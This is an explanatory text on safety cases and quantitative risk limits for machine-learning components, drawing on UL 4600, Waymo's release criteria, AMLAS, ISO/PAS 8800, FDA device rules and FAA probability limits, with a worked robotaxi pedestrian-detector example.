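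Adelard examined methods for proving mathematically that tiny changes to an image will not alter a model's answer, and concluded that they gave limited additional confidence. For autonomous vehicles, the risk from such changes was already very small. These proofs do not cover much larger changes, such as a pedestrian wearing an unusual coat.

### The assessor

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, experts on the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim traces to its evidence.

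An audit of this kind would probably catch a claim with no evidence behind it. It might also catch that the older mileage came from a different version than the June detector. It is less likely to establish whether the track trials used enough kinds of clothing, because judging that requires knowledge of the detector as well as the standard.

The company does not have to show its safety case to the public or any outside body. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements, without revealing the contents of the safety case.

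### Indicators that test the argument

A safety case is partly a prediction, and UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking it against events using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to respond.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

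The taxi operator could count late detections, in which the detector recognises a pedestrian only when the taxi is too close to stop. If one late detection in 100 causes a serious collision, as assumed earlier, the operator's limit corresponds to one late detection per 200,000 miles, or an average of 4.8 a week across the fleet. The operator could set its threshold at 12 in a week. At that average rate, 12 or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 250, so that many would strongly suggest that something had changed. The operator might need years to detect the same problem from serious collisions, which would average only 2.5 a year.

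After an alert, the operator could slow the taxis down, keep them out of certain districts, take them off the road, or change the software and training data. Two of the standard's requirements matter especially for retraining. The company must record which version of the system produced each piece of indicator data, and at every software update it must consider whether the indicators need to change. Otherwise, good results from June's detector could obscure the poor performance of a version released in July.

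An indicator can also stay within its threshold while its claim is false, for example because the fleet has no record of people it never detected. Ratiu and colleagues argue that no set of indicators can be sure to cover a complex system on open streets, and that a leading indicator may not leave enough time to act. They propose a second layer of monitoring that looks for losses no lower-level indicator predicted. This layer would reveal a gap in the indicators to the operator only after a loss.

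### How Waymo builds its argument

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides its software is ready. The main claim in its safety case is that the system has an "absence of unreasonable risk". In 2023 Favarò and colleagues divided the sources of that risk into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

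For each test method, the safety case includes the claims that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. The taxi operator could likewise first defend one serious collision per 20 million miles as a reasonable limit, and then present the evidence from its 60 million miles of driving. Separating the two claims makes strong evidence less likely to distract reviewers from a weak criterion.

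Waymo also maps what each method for judging driving behaviour covers:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the taxi or somebody else starts the conflict
- whether the method tests obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the result describes single events or averages

The map helps find gaps. For instance, the comparison with NIEON, Waymo's simulated attentive driver, covers only conflicts that other people start, so another method has to cover the ones the taxi starts.

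Waymo's safety case rests on the claim that its approval process, if staff apply it consistently, will keep the risk reasonable from one release to the next. A new software version therefore needs new test results but not a new argument, which suits a system that changes often. The safety case then depends on whether the process would reject an unsafe version.

### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. They fall roughly into three groups.

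| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Possible causes of each hazard, from faults to foreseeable misuse, against risk targets |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injury risk in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
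| Predicted driving | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Predicted driving | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Predicted driving | Rules of the road | Scores in traffic-law tests, and rates of compliance on the road or in simulation |
| Predicted driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
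| Predicted driving | High-severity situations | Performance where serious injury is possible, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Known problems and monitoring | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug, and whether staff have dealt with it |
| Known problems and monitoring | Risk management | Risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
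| Known problems and monitoring | Field safety | New dangers in the running service, which can lead Waymo to suspend it |

Several of these criteria cover problems that barely affect the average crash rate. For example, a taxi stuck in front of a fire engine would count under the impeded progress criterion. Waymo can measure success per encounter for the most important traffic rules, a kind of figure missing from NHTSA's public filing on school buses.

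Other criteria assess the work of Waymo's staff more than the driving. For system safety, Waymo tracks the share of planned analyses that staff have completed. A high share is reassuring only if staff planned the right analyses, so Waymo also reviews how broad and deep the analyses are.

The criterion for vulnerable road users is the obvious place to notice a weakness with wheelchairs. It combines the relevant results from all the other criteria with a qualitative review of notable events. But the published categories do not separate wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a weakness could still go unnoticed in the total unless somebody looked for it.

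Waymo bases its predictions on tests of the new version and on the records of earlier versions that behave similarly enough to be relevant. It also checks whether the new version is worse than earlier ones. This is a sensible response to retraining, but someone at the company has to judge which earlier versions are similar enough.

### Who approves a release

Approval passes through three levels. Each test method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

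The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding certain weather, introducing the software gradually, capping the total mileage, or dividing the miles unevenly between cities. Suppose the taxi operator's board fears that a new detector could cause as many as one serious collision per 5 million miles. If it caps the first stage at 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious collisions is at most 0.1. The cap limits the total harm, but it doesn't make a pedestrian crossing in front of one of those taxis any safer.

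The criteria may conflict. A new detector might lower the predicted collision rate by 10% but recognise wheelchair users later than the old one. Waymo has no formula for such cases. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion formally outranks the others, and that one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. Some single events, however, have blocked a release or restricted a service. In the wheelchair example, the board could reject the detector, keep it out of hospital districts or accept it.

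The 2025 paper also says that a fully numerical sum of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". UL 4600 highly recommends summing, so there is some tension between the standard and the practice of the largest American operator. Waymo's position is understandable, because a hacked car, a stranded taxi and a late detection cause different kinds of harm, and the estimates differ greatly in quality. The predicted collision rate does add up collisions from many causes, which partly addresses the problem of ten small risks. But the overall result is still the board's judgement, and another board could decide differently based on the same twelve reports.

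### Looking for confirming evidence

A company writes a safety case to show that its product is safe, so the people writing it may look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in a 2020 white paper. According to Favarò and colleagues, the concern is that companies build safety cases after the fact from the favourable parts of an analysis, and that neat trees of claims encourage this bias.

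The worst known example probably involves a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. It also concluded that a careful safety case would have found those hazards and prevented the loss. The review therefore supports Leveson's warning, but is not a reason to abandon safety cases.

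Waymo responds partly through its safety case template, which has one column for the limits of each piece of evidence and another for counterarguments, where authors must state alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Safety specialists who did not develop the test methods write the case, the owners of the methods check that it describes the methods accurately, and a third reviewer looks for bias. These are real safeguards, but they all depend on Waymo employees, and an author may fill the counterargument column with objections that are easy to answer.

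A stronger safeguard would be to reward someone for finding flaws in the safety case. The taxi operator could pay an outside team to find pedestrians its detector misses, and require an answer to each miss before release. If the team tried reflective strips, it would find a fault that rereading the safety case would not reveal.

### A bar the developer chooses

Under UL 4600, a company can write an excellent argument for a lenient limit. Koopman and Widen add that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to read a standard's definitions in whatever way costs least. Koopman helped to write the standard, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

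Defenders of UL 4600 can answer that a standards committee has no authority to decide how many deaths a society should accept. A fixed limit might also suit taxis in one city and be useless for trucks on a motorway. These are good reasons to leave the limit out of the standard, but then somebody else has to set it. The British principles and the UN rules partly do so by requiring vehicles to match a careful and competent driver. In the United States, no federal standard tests how well an automated system drives, so the developer's own choice of limit matters more.

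In 2021 Waymo proposed to NHTSA that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot see

The 2025 paper names what Waymo measures but gives no targets. It says industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, after a more precise discussion of which measurements to use. This order makes some sense, since a target for "improper stops" means little until companies agree on what counts as one. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. Waymo has published more about some of its methods elsewhere, and it releases crash data that outsiders can analyse.

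Crash data cannot fully replace the thresholds, because they show what happened after a release rather than what the board knew when it approved the release. Waymo was already using the twelve criteria in 2025, when NHTSA began investigating its taxis for passing stopped school buses. Outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was the test for the rules-of-the-road criterion, which may have missed the fault, or the target, since Waymo may have known about the fault and judged the risk acceptable.

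Waymo could fix part of this without revealing any software. Before each major release, it could publish its predicted collision and violation rates, and later add the actual rates beside them. A series of accurate predictions would be good evidence that the process works. Regulators could also inspect the thresholds in confidence, and the UN rules will give approval authorities a safety case to examine.

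### Whether safety cases make products safer

The effect of a safety case on safety is hard to measure. Companies that write good safety cases probably also test more carefully and employ more safety engineers, so comparing their accident rates with those of other companies would not isolate the effect of the safety case.

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but Waymo had been using its safety framework for years, and had launched driverless services in Arizona and California, before it set that framework out as a formal safety case. The underlying tests may therefore explain much of the good record, and the written argument very little. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues conceded that the quality of a safety argument does not show whether the driving system is good or bad.

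## From a vehicle's risk limit to a learned component

The standards discussed so far apply to whole vehicles, fleets or services. The engineers who train the taxi's pedestrian detector have to decide only whether this month's model is good enough to install. To do that, they have to convert the fleet's limit of one serious pedestrian collision per 20 million miles into a limit on the detector's mistakes.

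### Dividing the limit

Suppose a taxi has one critical pedestrian encounter per 1,000 miles, meaning one in which it will hit somebody unless it brakes or steers. The fleet then has 20,000 such encounters in 20 million miles. If every failure causes a serious collision, the taxis may fail in at most 1 of those 20,000, or 5 in 100,000.

The detector cannot use the whole allowance, because a taxi can also hit a person it has detected. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide such limits with a fault tree, which traces an accident at the top down to failures of individual components. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, engineers add their probabilities. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.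 For the taxis, the result might look like this:

| Source of failure | Share of the limit | Failures allowed per 100,000 critical encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | 50% | 2.5 |
| Predicting movement and planning a response | 30% | 1.5 |
| Brakes, steering and computer hardware | 10% | 0.5 |
| Reserve for causes nobody has listed | 10% | 0.5 |

The shares are a matter of judgement. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several divisions and choose the most practical one. A company that struggles to improve its detector could give it 60% of the vehicle's risk limit and hold the planning software to a stricter limit.

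With half the allowance, the detector is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 40,000 critical encounters. Showing that it meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 independent encounters without a failure, by the same calculation as for the fleet's 60-million-mile test. The fleet has 50,000 critical encounters a year, so collecting them on the road would take 2.4 years. Engineers will want to use recordings, staged trials and simulation instead.

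### Where the calculation breaks down

Video of just 4,000 encounters contains 120,000 frames if each pedestrian is in view for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. But those frames are not independent, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears reflective strips, and the detector misses these pedestrians in every frame but never misses anyone else. Its frame error rate is then only 0.1%, but it fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters, which is 40 times its limit.

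The assumption that every failure causes a serious collision makes the limit too strict. In the earlier calculation of missed detections, one collision in five was serious. If that holds here, the detector may fail in 1 of 8,000 critical encounters, and 24,000 encounters are enough for the test. But if the operator moves its taxis to busier streets with twice as many critical encounters per mile, the limit per encounter halves, even though the detector has not changed.

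A second sensor can reduce the testing needed if the two sensors fail independently. Suppose the cameras and a lidar each miss the pedestrian in 1 of 200 critical encounters, and the taxi fails only when both do. If their misses are independent, both miss in 1 of 40,000 encounters, which meets the limit. Engineers could then test each sensor on about 740 encounters. But heavy rain can affect both sensors at once. If the lidar also fails in a tenth of the cases that the cameras miss, the two fail together in 1 of 2,000 encounters, or 20 times the limit. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal this, and testing them together would again require 120,000 encounters.

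The mix of situations in test data may also differ from the mix on the road. Suppose the detector fails in 1 of 100,000 critical encounters by day and 1 of 10,000 by night.

| | Share at night | Failures per 100,000 encounters | Limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 1.9 | Met |
| Road | 40% | 4.6 | Exceeded |

The detector is the same in both rows, and nobody has mislabelled an image or miscounted a failure.

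### AMLAS, stage by stage

A single test is not enough evidence on its own, so engineers also justify how they specified, trained and checked the model. The best-known method for this is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) illustrates its six stages with a camera system that detects stop signs. Each stage adds a part to the component's safety case.

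| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames; report a nonexistent sign in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model | Score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, across a listed range of weather, lighting and damage |
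| Data | Include every type of sign, in every realistic combination of those conditions |

The first stage, scoping, produces the component's requirements. The permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles could be based on the performance of a careful and competent driver. Engineers divide that number by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then work out how many frames the decision software needs and how much distance the vehicle needs to stop. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for these intermediate steps, so a reader cannot check whether the 95% requirement is strict enough.

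The 95% also has to apply to each sign separately. At 30 miles an hour and ten frames a second, a car takes about 60 frames over the last 80 metres, so the detector may miss three of them, which is probably harmless. But a detector that detects 19 signs perfectly and misses the twentieth completely also succeeds in 95% of frames overall. The limit on false detections depends just as much on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, 1% allows up to 360 false stop signs an hour, which is tolerable only if the software waits to respond to a sign until the detector has detected it in several frames.

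In the second stage, engineers translate the component's requirements into terms that suit a model. For example, the original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* turns a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position into a rule that the box the model draws around a person may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes in one score between 0 and 1.

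They warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance. In their example, two models that score 0.90 may miss very different numbers of signs, so engineers must also show that any model with this score meets the three component requirements. For the taxi's detector, no formula converts a score of 0.90 into a rate of 1 failure in 40,000 encounters.

The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, a car for British roads learns from photographs taken in Germany, so engineers remove signs that Britain does not use. They have too few pictures of some wildlife warnings, so they merge these signs into one category. Merging may be sensible for deer and cattle warnings, but merging categories of people would be dangerous. If the taxi operator had few pictures of wheelchair users and merged them into "pedestrians", its data would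 look balanced, but the results would no longer show the weakness in recognising wheelchair users.

Training is the fourth stage. Developers log their decisions, such as starting from a model built for an autonomous truck, and the reasons for them. Training involves chance, so they produce many different models and choose the one with the best trade-off between missing signs and detecting signs that aren't there.

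In the fifth stage, people outside the development team verify the chosen model on data its developers have not used. They deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, more often than these occur on the road. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate cannot be taken as the model's error rate on the road.

The sixth stage, deployment, covers installing the model in the vehicle and using it there. The vehicle's computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise parameters, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. Afterwards they monitor the model and their own assumptions. Monitoring assumptions proved useful for an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that its designers had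 not listed.

AMLAS takes the vehicle's requirements as an input and assumes they are correct. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Paterson and colleagues also list basic questions that remain open, including how to define precise safety metrics for a model and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the British worked case

For the same problem, carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it for the British standards body BSI. Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS and uses the same stop signs and nearly the same requirements, so the worked case shows that the two methods are compatible but does not provide independent support for either.

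ISO/PAS 8800 asks engineers to trace each safety requirement to a requirement on the larger system, or to a known weakness and what might trigger it. If the model misses a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions, its developers must also tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only up to a certain level of fog. If the taxi operator's detector fails in 5 of 100,000 critical encounters in fog, the operator could likewise keep the taxis off the road in fog, or it could find another component whose allowance can be reduced to compensate.

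The data requirements are hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 types of sign, but the collection has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, and the engineers fill gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare, some of it made by generative AI. They check samples of these images for realism, but an image can look realistic to a person and still lack whatever confuses a camera in real rain.

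A data set large enough to train a good model can be far too small to demonstrate a low failure rate. The engineers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, an average of about 240 per type of sign. If a model recognised all 240 stop signs, this would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 80 stop signs.

Verification uses a separate data set, made by people who did not develop the model. Each test needs a pass or fail criterion, and verification must also check for unintended behaviour. In the worked example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The stated aim was to detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins reports no human results for comparison. Somebody would also have to establish how much real fog corresponds to 0.5.

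The worked case does not cover monitoring. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to plan for safety during operation, including ways to limit the harm from weaknesses that emerge after release, and to use what they learn in later data sets. As one safeguard in Hawkins's design, software running while the car drives rejects images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and can then put the vehicle into a safe state. This would not help the road worker in reflective strips, because the image of her is clear.

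For other industries, ISO/IEC's more general technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. A simple radar brake that can override the taxi's learned software would be an example of the second.

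ISO/IEC is developing a new series, TS 22440, to replace TR 5469, which remains the published document for now. It registered the first part in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes this part as setting requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI lists no change of scope from the original document. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

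### Weighting errors by how often they matter

The day-and-night example went wrong because the test set and the road contained different mixtures of cases. Dong and colleagues try to correct for this with a reliability model for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate two things for each cell: how often the system will meet such an input in use, and how often the classifier gets it wrong. Then they combine the two:

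Failure rate = sum over all cells of [P(input falls in the cell) × P(error within the cell)]

Engineers call the first set of probabilities the operational profile. For the taxi's detector, the night-time cells would count for 40% of the total, no matter how few night images the test set contained.

The method finds the error rate within a cell by slightly varying the inputs there and checking the classifier's answers. This requires knowing the right answer for each variation, so the cells are made smaller than the shortest distance between two known examples from different categories. Everything in one cell should then belong to the same category.

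They first tried the method on artificial data sets in which each input is a point on a square. The main example had 62,500 cells.

| Data set | Errors on an ordinary test set | Average error rate across cells | Weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by more than half, because many inputs fall near the boundary between categories, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. But the weighted figure is still far below the ordinary error rate. If the test points represent real use, both figures should estimate roughly the same thing, so a gap this large needs an explanation.

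One possible cause is the treatment of cells that contain no labelled examples. Dong and colleagues take the classifier's most common output in such a cell as correct. This works if errors are scattered, but not if the classifier is consistently wrong. If the taxi's detector never recognises people in reflective strips, and nobody has labelled such an image, the method would treat "no person" as the correct output and count every miss as a success. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong where a model fails across a whole region, and suggest paying people to label more cases.

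A small colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so nobody can examine every cell of the input space. Researchers therefore compress the images to a handful of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. They have tried this on standard image collections, a simulated underwater robot and a real ground robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign.

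Training a model on images altered to fool it usually makes its answers steadier, and the method showed lower failure rates for several models trained this way. For the ground robot, however, this training cut the accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such training can make a model less reliable overall.

The method also treats successive inputs as independent, although video frames are not, and it covers only object classification. A taxi must also locate a pedestrian, detect her soon enough and keep track of her.

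### Two claims about one detector

A low failure rate and a careful development process are different reasons to accept a detector, so it helps to argue them as separate claims. The first claim is that the failure rate is below a numerical target, such as 1 in 40,000 critical encounters, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

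Showing that a component meets its risk target can't replace showing that its developers did everything practicable to reduce risk, or vice versa. Suppose the best sign reader anyone can build misreads one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have done everything practicable, but a car that relies on it alone would still run too many stop signs. Another component, such as a detector, might meet its target even though spending another £200,000 on labelled images would prevent a serious collision.

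The claims also need different evidence. Developers can support the second claim by showing that they kept improving the training data and the model until further work brought little benefit. They cannot use the results of that work to support the first claim, which is numerical, because they adjusted the model to improve those results. The numerical claim needs fresh test data that represent real use, and a result that nobody then uses to improve the model.

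Specification and monitoring in operation affect both claims. A poor description of where the taxis will drive undermines the numerical target and hides practicable improvements. After release, monitoring can show that the streets no longer resemble the test data, and it can supply new training examples.

### How far to trust the argument

Even a well-organised argument can rest on weak evidence. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), describe an "assurance gap" between the failure rate that engineers estimate and the rate that occurs in use. They borrow a scale with four levels of uncertainty from economics. Applied to the detector's 120,000 encounters, it looks like this:

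| Level | Source of uncertainty | Question about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | How much would the number of failures vary if the taxis repeated the test? |
| 2 | Limited evidence | How confident can engineers be in a rate based on 120,000 encounters? |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Do these encounters represent the streets where the taxis will drive? |
| 4 | Limited understanding | Do engineers know which features of people and streets cause misses? |

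The 95% figure covers only the first two levels. More encounters of the same kind would raise it to 99% but would not reduce the uncertainty at the third or fourth. The Fraunhofer researchers count an argument as strong only if the uncertainty is mild at every level, meaning that people know enough to judge precisely.

They apply the scale to a pedestrian detector and find the most serious trouble at level 4, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest changing the task so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. A taxi that brakes for any large object in its path does not need to recognise a person in a carnival costume as a pedestrian, but it will also brake more often for things like empty boxes. They also suggest restricting where the system operates and continuing to collect evidence after release.

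A common safeguard, software that detects unfamiliar inputs and warns the car's other systems, has the same weakness. To test it, developers need examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they need a clear idea of what counts as familiar. Real examples are rare, and it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or something else caused a particular mistake.

Several researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence score for a whole safety case. According to the Fraunhofer researchers, these methods need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, but those values are partly subjective. If a reviewer assigns 90% confidence to the claim that the test streets are representative, that opinion enters the calculation as if it were a measurement.

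### What a claim about the detector can establish

The strongest realistic claim for the taxi's detector would be roughly that, with 95% confidence, the June version running on the taxi's own computer fails in fewer than 1 of 40,000 critical encounters of the kinds and proportions in the test set. The operator can check this claim before using the model to carry passengers, and can use the same recorded encounters to compare the June version with the May one.

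Engineers can use tests of this kind to eliminate poor detectors in days, even if proving that a detector is good enough takes years. In 1,000 independent encounters that match those on the road, a detector whose failure rate is right at its limit would fail at least once only 2.5% of the time, and twice or more only about 0.03% of the time. Two failures are therefore strong grounds for rejection, while a test with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 330.

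Recordings lose some of their value with reuse. If the July version fails on a recorded encounter and engineers retrain it until it passes, that encounter is no longer a fair test. An operator that releases a new version every month needs a steady supply of encounters that its developers have never seen.

The claim also provides little information about small groups. If wheelchair users account for 1% of critical encounters, the fleet has about 500 such encounters a year. Showing that the detector meets the 1 in 40,000 limit for wheelchair users alone would take 120,000 such encounters, or 240 years. Staged trials can expose a large weakness much sooner, but they cannot demonstrate a rate that low.

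The claim also cannot establish that the taxis are safe, however good the detector is. A taxi may detect a pedestrian in time and then swerve into a cyclist, or stop correctly for the pedestrian and block an ambulance. The detector's limit also depends on assumptions, including that critical encounters occur once per 1,000 miles and that the detector gets half of the allowance. The operator has to check those figures on the road. If critical encounters turn out to be twice as common, the detector will need a stricter limit, even if it has already passed its test.

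## How medical, aviation and rail rules limit risk

The taxi operator chose its own limit of one serious pedestrian collision per 20 million miles, but makers of medical devices, aircraft and trains have less freedom to set theirs. Medical regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients, while aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each severity of outcome. EU rail law lets the company proposing a change choose among three ways to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

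### Medicine: risk against benefit

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the device. The standard contains no numerical limit. The manufacturer keeps its analysis, decisions and test results in a risk management file. If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer tries safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. If the risk still fails and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may proceed only if the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. It must also judge whether all the remaining risks are acceptable when taken together.

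The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 keeps the older requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", but defines the phrase to mean as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. For example, a company need not make a cancer detector more sensitive if the change would find one more tumour but send 500 healthy people for biopsies, because that would do more harm than good. The definition does not mention cost, so it is less helpful for deciding whether a company may omit a safety measure only because it is expensive.

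In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" for medical devices. A device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. For most machine learning devices, the manufacturer takes a shorter route and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

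### A device that screens for eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

The company's risk file is not public, but the FDA published the main risks it considered. If the software misses the disease, treatment may come too late to save the patient's sight. If it wrongly reports disease, the patient has an unnecessary examination. The operator may also take unusable photographs. The controls follow the order in ISO 14971. The software checks image quality before giving a result, the staff receive training, and the instructions exclude patients who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Those exclusions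 work much like a car's operational design domain.

For clinical evidence, the company tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Expert readers, working from more detailed images, decided which patients really had more than mild disease. The results for the 819 patients with usable data were:

| | Device reports disease | Device reports no disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Disease present (198)** | 173 | 25 |
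| **Disease absent (621)** | 65 | 556 |

The device found 87.4% of the patients with disease, against a goal of 85% set in advance, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, against a goal of 82.5%. With only 198 diseased patients, the true detection rate could be from about 82% to 91%, so the trial does not firmly establish that it is above 85%.

The FDA compared the device with what would otherwise happen to these patients. The device misses one diseased patient in eight, a rate that would be terrible for a pedestrian detector, but the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Among 500 diseased patients who would have had no examination, the device would find about 437. The other 63 would probably have gone undiagnosed anyway, although a false all-clear might make some of them slower to seek help. The balance is less favourable for patients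 who would otherwise have seen a good specialist.

This reasoning applies poorly to taxis. A patient who risks a misdiagnosis might also keep her sight because of the test, and she can refuse it. A pedestrian bears the risk from a passing taxi without getting a ride or being asked for consent.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining slow. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve specified future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

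Suppose the maker of a retinal screening device wants to retrain its model every year and add a second type of camera. Its plan could specify where the new images will come from, how the company will keep test patients separate from training patients, and what score each new model must reach. If a model passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as detecting glaucoma as well, needs a new review.

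The plan limits risk only if its tests reliably reject inadequate models. Suppose a new model must detect disease in at least 87% of 200 patients who have it. A model with a true detection rate of 84% would still pass about one time in seven. If the company tried five such models, each on a new set of 200 patients, the chance that at least one would pass is more than half. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires a larger test. It also requires separate results for important groups of patients.

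A change control plan could also suit the detector that the taxi operator updates each month. Under the Dutch proposal for the UN rules, regulators would audit the company's process for making updates. A change control plan is more specific because the regulator also approves in advance which changes the company may make and which tests each change must pass.

### Aviation: a probability for each outcome

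The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out its limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to showing that an airliner's systems are safe. Engineers work out the worst effect of each failure, and its severity determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. Severity also determines the development assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The last column below uses the same calculation as the taxi fleet's 60-million-mile test.

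| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual development level | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
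| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |

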